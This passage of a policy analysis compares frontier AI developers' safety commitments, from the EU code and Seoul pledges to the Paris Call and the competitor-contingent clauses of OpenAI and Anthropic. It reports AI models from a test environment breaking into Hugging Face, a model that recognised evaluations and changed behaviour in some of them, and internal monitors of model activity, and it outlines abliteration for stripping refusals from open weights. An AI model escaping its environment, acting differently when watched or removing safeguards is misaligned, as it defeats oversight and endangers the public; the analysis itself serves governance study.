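These differences had little practical effect in the first year because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

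Meta's refusal to sign the code was therefore a smaller departure than a refusal to sign at Seoul would have been. Meta gave up a convenient way of meeting duties that it still has, whereas a company that rejected the Seoul commitments would have had no duty to produce a framework.

Signing the code also does not guarantee that the regulator hears about problems first. OpenAI, which signed it, confirmed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The code was meant to prevent this situation, but his complaint does not establish that OpenAI broke it, since a company may have several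 days to report an incident and not every incident counts as serious.

### xAI signs one chapter

xAI took a middle course. On 31 July 2025 it said it would sign the safety and security chapter alone, as reported in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In a statement carried by The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". The Commission responded that xAI would have to show by other adequate means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

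xAI had still not published its safety report on Grok 4 when it made this announcement. Rivals were calling the company reckless, but it accepted the safety chapter, which Meta rejected even though Boaz Barak had just listed Meta among the companies that publish model cards.

xAI's choice also makes Meta's refusal harder to defend on safety grounds. A company that dislikes the copyright rules can reject them and still accept the safety rules. Meta announced its decision before xAI did, but the Commission set no deadline for signing, and Meta has not joined since. Either it objects to something in the safety chapter too, or it does not want to endorse any part of the code. Kaplan's statement fits both explanations.

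### Mistral's argument for open models

Mistral releases the weights of many of its models, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* includes Mistral's response to the failing grade the Future of Life Institute gave it in July 2026. Mistral said the institute's approach penalised open models, and argued that businesses using its models decide how to adapt them and can add the safety controls they need. It also described "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe" as a risk in itself, and presented open models that outsiders can examine as the remedy.

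Open weights do make outside scrutiny easier. Outsiders who wanted to check xAI's claims about Grok 4 had to test a product that the company could change at any time. With open weights, a researcher can keep a fixed copy, repeat another team's test exactly, and examine the model's internals as well as its answers. But this scrutiny mostly begins after release. If researchers then find that a Mistral model can help someone build a weapon, people who would use it that way may already have a copy, and Mistral cannot recall it.

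Its argument about users holds for only some of them. A bank that runs a Mistral model for its customers wants the model to behave safely and will pay for filters. Someone planning an attack wants a model without safeguards, and open weights let that person remove them. One method is to train the model further on answers that comply with harmful requests. Another, called abliteration, requires no further training. A person compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on harmless ones, finds the pattern that accompanies refusal, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. The model stops refusing but keeps most of its knowledge. The developer's filters and account checks do not apply to a copy on someone else's machine.

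How much this matters depends on what the model can do. An attacker gains little by removing the safeguards from a model that knows little about viruses, and Mistral could reasonably argue that its models are not capable enough to be dangerous in this way. To argue this convincingly, it would have to state what level of ability would worry it, roughly as a safety framework does, and publish tests showing that its models fall below that level, roughly as a system card does.

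Openness doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework either. Meta, long the best-known American developer of open models, wrote one that covers both open and closed releases, and in it Meta makes the same point that outsiders can inspect open models. Mistral could have done the same. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Mistral's leaders had a more basic disagreement, since they "consistently" downplay and sometimes dismiss the risks of the most advanced AI. If so, Mistral could have declined to sign at Seoul and said why, as Meta did with the EU code.

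Mistral may have a framework that the public has not seen. It signed all three chapters of the EU code, and so promised to write a framework and give it to the AI Office if it offers a model with systemic risk in Europe. A framework shared only with the AI Office would satisfy the code but not the Seoul commitment.

### What China asks of DeepSeek

DeepSeek made no promise at Seoul that it could have broken, but Chinese law does impose duties on it. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated content.

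A technical standard issued in 2024 describes how to carry out the assessment. The company assembles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. This requirement is more specific than those in many Western frameworks, and the state can bar a service that fails from the market. But the standard deals mainly with what a chatbot says, including political content that the government forbids, discrimination, and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass without anyone learning whether it would help a novice make a pathogen.

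In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed voluntary AI safety commitments organised by a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data, and be more open about their work. METR's index of frameworks includes a Carnegie article on how these commitments mirror the ones made at Seoul. However, the Chinese signatories did not promise to publish thresholds at which they would hold a model back, which is the part of the Seoul text that critics have used most.

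In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that DeepSeek's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", and they called leaving such questions entirely to the government "complete passivity". That is a little harsh, since DeepSeek obeys binding rules and many of its Western rivals are criticized for having none. The better criticism is that the Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in China, while DeepSeek releases its weights worldwide. Chinese assessments of the public service were not designed to cover a copy of R1 that someone in another country has downloaded and stripped of its safeguards.

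### Meta publishes more than it signed for

On 8 April 2026, nine months after refusing to sign the EU code, Meta released a new version of its safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta called the update "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, in a new section, loss of control.

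Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome it must prevent, describes how an attacker or a model could cause it, lists the abilities this would take, and tests for them. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software at much lower cost than teams of human experts, who would need a month or more to find them. Meta first rates the model's risk without safeguards as moderate, high or critical. A model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the scenarios, and Meta may then release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

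The company also promises a report on every frontier release, whether open or closed. Each report should describe how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and what access outside evaluators had. It should also explain, as far as is safe, why Meta has removed any information. This is much more specific than the 2023 White House promise, but Meta sets no deadline and commits only to publishing "in a timely manner".

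The new framework is weaker in one important respect. Under the earlier version, Meta would stop developing a model at critical risk. The heading for that level is now "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue if it judges the catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels". At this level, it will protect the weights from theft only as far as is "commercially practicable". The Chief AI Officer oversees the testing and can also approve the release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked Meta to make its thresholds measurable and to arrange audits.

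Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model under the new framework, on the same day (Fortune, 2026). It kept the model's weights private, a break with its past that *Life After Llama* called "a significant loss for the developer community". With private weights, Meta can use the filters and monitoring that Mistral cannot impose on people who download its models.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long. Meta mentioned it in the launch-day announcement, but the document is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. If no earlier version was available, Meta was about as late as Google was with its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

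The contents are much better than Google's were. Meta reports that, before it added safeguards, it could not rule out that Muse Spark would materially help someone with a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model high risk. With the safeguards in place, the model refused 98% of the requests in one test of hazardous biology, compared with 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta ran this comparison itself, but it also published less favorable results. On AgentHarm, Muse Spark went along with 26% of harmful tasks, compared with 8% for Opus 4.6 and 10% for GPT-5.4.

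Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, told Meta that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta investigated and found evidence that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole set of tests look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

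Meta has continued to publish safety reports. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 is dated 9 July, the day Meta released the model (Meta, 2026).

None of this depended on signing the EU code, while eight of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul have not published the full framework they promised. A signature is a poor guide to what a company will publish, at least for the companies compared here. Meta may not have acted purely by choice, though, because its duties under the AI Act applied whether or not it signed, and the Commission was about to gain the power to enforce them.

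### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace where companies and governments agreed a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The declaration remained open, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted Sakana AI.

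The table compares the main developers' positions.

| Company | EU code | Seoul commitments | Published framework | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | All chapters | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Google | All chapters | Signed | Yes | Not signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Yes | Not signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Yes | Not signed |
| Mistral | All chapters | Signed | No | Signed |
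| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | No | Not signed |

The developers who signed in Paris promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to having ways to shut a model down, including during training and when only their own staff use it. This goes beyond most earlier promises, which dealt mainly with release. They agree, along with the governments and researchers, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies' results much easier to compare. They also agree to share warnings about serious incidents.

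The promise on outside testing is much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that allows no outside testing could cite either phrase and change nothing. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The signatories called for "tangible and immediate results" in several areas. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among them, while the Canadian version omits the word, and neither version specifies who would do the verifying.

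The developers who signed, including Mistral, also "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards", giving abliteration as an example, and add that any response should preserve the benefits of open models. Four months earlier, Mistral had defended its openness in a statement to Axios without mentioning this danger. It has now recognised the main objection to its position but has not said how it will respond.

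Neither Google nor Meta is known to have given a reason for staying out. Meta's absence is consistent with its earlier refusal of the EU code, but the company does not object to every voluntary agreement. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and circulated the draft, as Stan (2026) recounted in *'This is a start'*. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The one-page text calls for four layers of safety controls and sets no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though they were represented at the lunch where the executives agreed to it.

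Google's decision not to sign in Paris is more puzzling, since it had accepted the whole EU code and already publishes much of what the Paris signatories promise to disclose. It may have preferred to follow the US government, which took part in the Paris meeting through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but did not sign. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists both Google and OpenAI as signers of the White House accord, and OpenAI later signed in Paris too.

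## OpenAI and Anthropic tie their safeguards to what rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did, and made its most demanding safeguards depend partly on other companies' safeguards. Safety promises whose strength depends on what rival developers do are called competitor-contingent commitments. Both companies argue, in similar terms, that one developer's caution protects the public less when others are careless.

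### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

The clause appears under the heading "Marginal risk" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond the risk from other available models. If a rival sells a model that will explain to anyone how to grow a pathogen, anyone ChatGPT refuses can use that model instead. OpenAI's filters then prevent fewer attacks than they used to, but they still cost money and sometimes block honest biologists.

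OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of danger, on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

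The public acknowledgement is the easiest part for outsiders to check. Confirming what a rival has done is harder, because OpenAI would have to test the rival's model for dangerous abilities and find out what protects it. Companies keep many of their security measures secret.

OpenAI added the last condition to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It stops OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the careless company's, but OpenAI could still weaken them a lot. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 60% (both figures are invented), OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might rule that out, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

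Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The four conditions do not apply to this judgment. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary release decision because a rival's were weak. It would not have to announce an adjustment, although it does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

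OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. The clause requires OpenAI to disclose any use publicly, so either OpenAI has never used it or it broke that condition. OpenAI had a plausible occasion to use it within three months of adopting it, when xAI released Grok 4 with expert-level knowledge of virology and, according to AI Lab Watch, no meaningful guardrails. OpenAI could have argued that xAI had raised the baseline level of risk, but it would first have needed to confirm that Grok 4 was dangerous.

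### What the August 2026 rewrite means for the clause

OpenAI's own models put the framework under much greater strain in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, the company determined that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

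OpenAI also described a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages OpenAI's safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new system's computing use as "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI's estimate is about 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, which is a smaller share of the company's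 total computing.

OpenAI accepted these disadvantages without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The framework requires it to halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped much of the work on Astra and let some continue in environments that met its new security rules. Whether that counts as a halt is debatable, but OpenAI was adding safeguards, while the competitor clause is meant to let it remove them.

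OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In its own post, OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the document and did not mention the competitor clause, which was added in April 2025. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra "Critical" under the existing framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". No replacement is known to have appeared since, so the clause still stands, and OpenAI has not said whether it will keep it.

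### How Google and Meta word the same idea

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser than OpenAI's. Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI has to point to a particular rival and model before it adjusts its safeguards. Google set no such condition, and it did not promise to announce a change or to keep its safeguards above its rivals' level.

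Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the top risk level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. A model cannot uniquely enable something that a competitor's model already makes possible, so a competitor's release could move Meta's model down a level even if that model had not changed. Meta's current framework uses a "substantially contribute" test, which several companies' models could meet at once.

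OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI. Importantly, OpenAI's baseline is fixed, unlike Meta's.

### How small additions become a large one

An example with invented figures shows why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year before any company sells a capable model with weak safeguards. Five companies then release one each. The table gives the yearly chance of an attack after each release, under two assumptions about how attackers use the models.

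| Weakly protected models on sale | Each model gives attackers something new | Any one model gives attackers all they need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| One | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Two | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Three | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Four | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Five | 2.5% | 2.5% |

If each model gives attackers something new, every company can truthfully report that it added only 0.3 percentage points to the existing risk, and can attribute that existing risk to the companies before it. But together they have multiplied the yearly risk by two and a half, which raises the chance of at least one attack over ten years from about 10% to about 22%.

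In the other column, the first company raises the risk by 1.5 points and the other four add nothing, because attackers already have what they need. Once all five models are on sale, withdrawing any one of them, even the first, would change nothing. Every company's marginal risk is then zero, even though the risk would have stayed at 1% if none of the five had released a model.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. If the fifth company had to compare the world after its release with the world before any of these models existed, it would report a rise from 1% to 2.5%, and so would each of the others. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, with 2021 as its reference year for biology. Anthropic does something similar for novel weapons, using the best AI models of 2023. But when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may take account of what rivals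 have since released, so every careless release raises the baseline.

Marginal risk is the correct thing to measure when one company is deciding alone and no other will react. In the right-hand column, a government that forced only the fifth company to add safeguards would impose a cost and prevent no attacks. But marginal risk is a poor rule for a whole industry, because every company can meet it while the total risk keeps rising.

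### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has made allowances for what competitors do since its first version in September 2023, but at first these were very narrow. Anthropic said that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic's example was a case where a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help to stop it.

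Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, contained a much wider exception, which ordinary competition could trigger. A rival developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a disaster. It only had to pass, or be about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and it said it would invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

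Few readers seem to have noticed the exception, because Anthropic put it in a footnote. The opening lines of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

Anthropic also loosened some rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses it found in the policy's first year, including a round of evaluations that it finished three days late. It responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic requires once a model might help people make weapons. Anthropic released its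 first model under ASL-3 eight days after the change.

By February 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold in its policy. Once its models could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include this threshold.

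A critic could say that Anthropic removed a barrier just before reaching it. That could be true, and Anthropic's defenders could still be right to cite the same episode as evidence for one of the company's main complaints about its old policy. As Williams and Freund describe the complaint, if crossing a threshold obliges a company to take very expensive steps, or even to pause, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

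### What version 3.0 dropped and what it kept

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. This version removed language implying that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also divided the policy's former promises into plans that Anthropic will carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. The table summarises the plans and recommendations in version 3.4 (2026).

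| What AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends every frontier developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and brief policymakers on the worst threats | The same for well-funded teams, probably with security that could resist a state |
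| Sabotage important work from a position of trust | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk | Its AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, and publish externally reviewed reports | Neither state-backed users, nor insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

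Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation anyway for known weapons and for sabotage, though it doesn't guarantee this. The split therefore matters most for new weapons and automated research, where the recommended security is hardest to achieve. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's development of version 3.0, stressed how much effort even the ASL-3 protections had taken. He also argued that no one can yet reach the highest level of security on a scale devised by RAND, a US research institute.

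Anthropic's threshold for automated research is high. Its models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress must double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' progress in one. If researchers normally make training nine times more effective in a year, the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81 times. Readers could easily take "double" to mean 18 times instead, and Anthropic revised its definition in April after some found the original wording ambiguous.

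In place of the pledge to pause, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report assesses the combined danger from Anthropic's public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If its decision relies partly on marginal risk, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. This is a stronger internal check than OpenAI applies to its competitor clause, but Anthropic does not have to stay above its rivals' level of protection.

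Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". By 2 April 2026 it had met two of them by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, and Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed ones.

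Anthropic has revised its policy several times since February. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. This gives outsiders little assurance, since any company can pause its own work without a policy that permits it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

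### When rivals' conduct obliges Anthropic to do more

Anthropic will go beyond its own plans in three situations, which it covers mainly in an appendix on competitors.

Anthropic commits to following its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. Much depends on which developers count as relevant and on how Anthropic could know what they are doing. It can read a rival's system card, but it can't inspect the rival's defences against theft or its internal monitoring. If even one company at the frontier isn't following the recommendations, that might be enough to release Anthropic from the commitment.

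Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic would also adopt stronger safeguards if it had a clear lead, because it could then slow down without letting a less careful company overtake it. But leads at the frontier can be short. In the summer of 2026, for example, xAI caught up with one of OpenAI's leading models.

Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can match them at a similar cost. For example, if Google found a cheap filter that stopped twice as many attempts to get around a model's refusals, Anthropic would have to try to match it, even if every other company ignored it. Williams and Freund welcome this promise because it pushes standards upwards, and they want other companies to copy it.

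If none of these situations holds, Anthropic is committed only to its own plans and reports. This could happen in a race against careless rivals, and Anthropic thinks such a race is likely enough to prepare for.

Both the old exception and the new commitments make Anthropic's safeguards depend on its competitors, but Williams and Freund point out that the starting point has changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and needs a reason to raise them. This makes a large difference because usually nobody knows much about what rivals are doing, and Anthropic can now carry on despite that uncertainty, where the old policy favoured caution.

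### Anthropic's argument, step by step

In the introduction to its policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if everyone held back, but each fears the cost of holding back alone. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all AI developers do together.
2. If one careful developer paused, others might carry on without strong safeguards.
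3. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.
5. So Anthropic should not promise to pause, or to meet every industry-wide recommendation, regardless of what others do.

One company's weak safeguards can make other companies' safeguards less effective, but this matters more for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected model, so a single careless company can undo much of the others' work. The risk of sabotage by a model inside Anthropic, however, depends largely on how well Anthropic monitors its own systems, and that monitoring is just as useful when a rival is careless.

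The claim that others would carry on is a prediction, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's pause in August offers some evidence of how stopping alone affects a developer. OpenAI held back its largest training run and still launched Astra within weeks, so a developer can withstand a short pause. But that pause lasted a fortnight, much shorter than the open-ended halt that Anthropic's old policy might have required.

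The third premise, that pausing means losing the ability to do research, is the weakest, because a company that stops training larger models can still study the ones it has. Anthropic could answer that it needs revenue to pay for computing, and that the most worrying behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. Both points become stronger the longer the pause lasts. The premise also depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier making the world safer overall, but its products may be one reason its rivals hurry. Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest here, since the argument's conclusion is that it should keep selling its best models.

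Even if every premise is right, the possibility that a pause would sometimes do harm justifies only an exception to the pledge, and Anthropic already had one. To justify dropping the pledge altogether, Anthropic has to show that the exception did not work.

The argument is also limited to safeguards so burdensome that a developer could lose its place at the frontier by adopting them. Publishing a system card on the day of release is far less burdensome, so the argument doesn't justify Google's delay in publishing one for Gemini 2.5 Pro or xAI's six weeks without one for Grok 4. Anthropic itself promises to publish its reports whatever its rivals do.

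### When conditional promises are enough

Whether "we will hold back if you do" can work depends on what each company gains by breaking the deal. The table shows two imaginary companies, A and B, which each decide whether to hold back or race ahead. Each pair of invented scores lists A's first, then B's. A higher score means a better result for that company, counting everything it cares about, including its own safety.

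| What the companies do | Racing alone gains little | Racing alone gains a lot | Racing alone gains a lot, but racers pay a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| A races, B holds back | 3, 0 | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

When racing alone gains little, each company prefers to hold back if the other does, because it gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get by racing. If the other races, it prefers to race too, because holding back alone would get it 0 instead of 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Conditional promises suit it well because neither company is tempted to cheat, so each only needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

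If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it holds back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it races, so holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Now suppose A has four rivals, and any one of them racing would spoil the result. If A thinks each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just under two-thirds. In a crowded industry, companies that would all prefer to be careful may still race because they can't be sure of one another.

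If company A promises to hold back whatever company B does, and B believes it, B's best choice is to hold back too. Anthropic gave up this advantage when it tied its safeguards to what rivals do. Two companies that each promise to follow the other can both race without breaking their promises. The drawback of an unconditional promise is that A ends up with nothing if it is wrong about what B wants.

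When racing alone gains a lot, A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to hold back if the other does is unlikely to prevent this, because each company gains by breaking it. The promise can still work if each company can detect cheating and respond before the cheater benefits, but a secret training run may go undiscovered for months.

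If a government takes 3 points from any company that races, each company does better by holding back, whatever the other does. The companies then don't have to trust each other, but they do have to trust the government to catch cheats.

Nobody knows which column the real companies are in, and the answer probably differs from one safeguard to another. A company loses few customers by blocking questions about pathogens. But it could permanently lose its lead by slowing down just as AI begins to automate AI research, if the first company to automate that research keeps getting further ahead. Anthropic's conditional promises are therefore likely to be least reliable for automated AI research, the ability it worries about most.

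### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pledge to pause. They thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have brought intense public scrutiny and perhaps government action, whereas Anthropic will attract much less attention if it judges the danger too high in a Risk Report and releases the model anyway. A pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it, which might have prompted others to act.

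They came to worry less about this, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because the exception had always made the pledge conditional. These reasons reassure people who had read the footnote but do little to reassure anyone who believed Anthropic would pause.

Some of those people say they have lost trust in the company. Karnofsky calls the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in version 3.0. The dispute is partly about the word "implied", because others argue that the old promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. They have the better case, since Anthropic stated the commitment in the policy's opening lines and put the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. Outside reviewers have since complained of moving goalposts.

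The main defence is that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic had three choices once it could not meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about its risks, which is the option they prefer.

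Anthropic could instead have kept the pledge and fixed the exception. It could have moved the exception out of the footnote and adopted conditions like OpenAI's, including a public announcement and a promise to stay more protective than the rival. It could also have added its new rule that the board must approve any decision based on marginal risk. That would have reduced the temptation to understate the risk while leaving the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic might reply that a pledge nobody expects it to keep misleads the public, however carefully it words the exception.

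Williams and Freund list other promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone. It could commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the goals in its roadmap, or require the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would put it at much of a disadvantage. They also complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. Version 3.0 required outside review of a report only when the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had removed a significant amount from the report. Anthropic answered that few established organisations could do such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with reviewers would encourage people to set such organisations up. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request reviews, which meets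 part of their complaint.

They also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Many developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so its opinion that a promise to pause is unrealistic carries more weight than the same opinion from a company that never made that promise.

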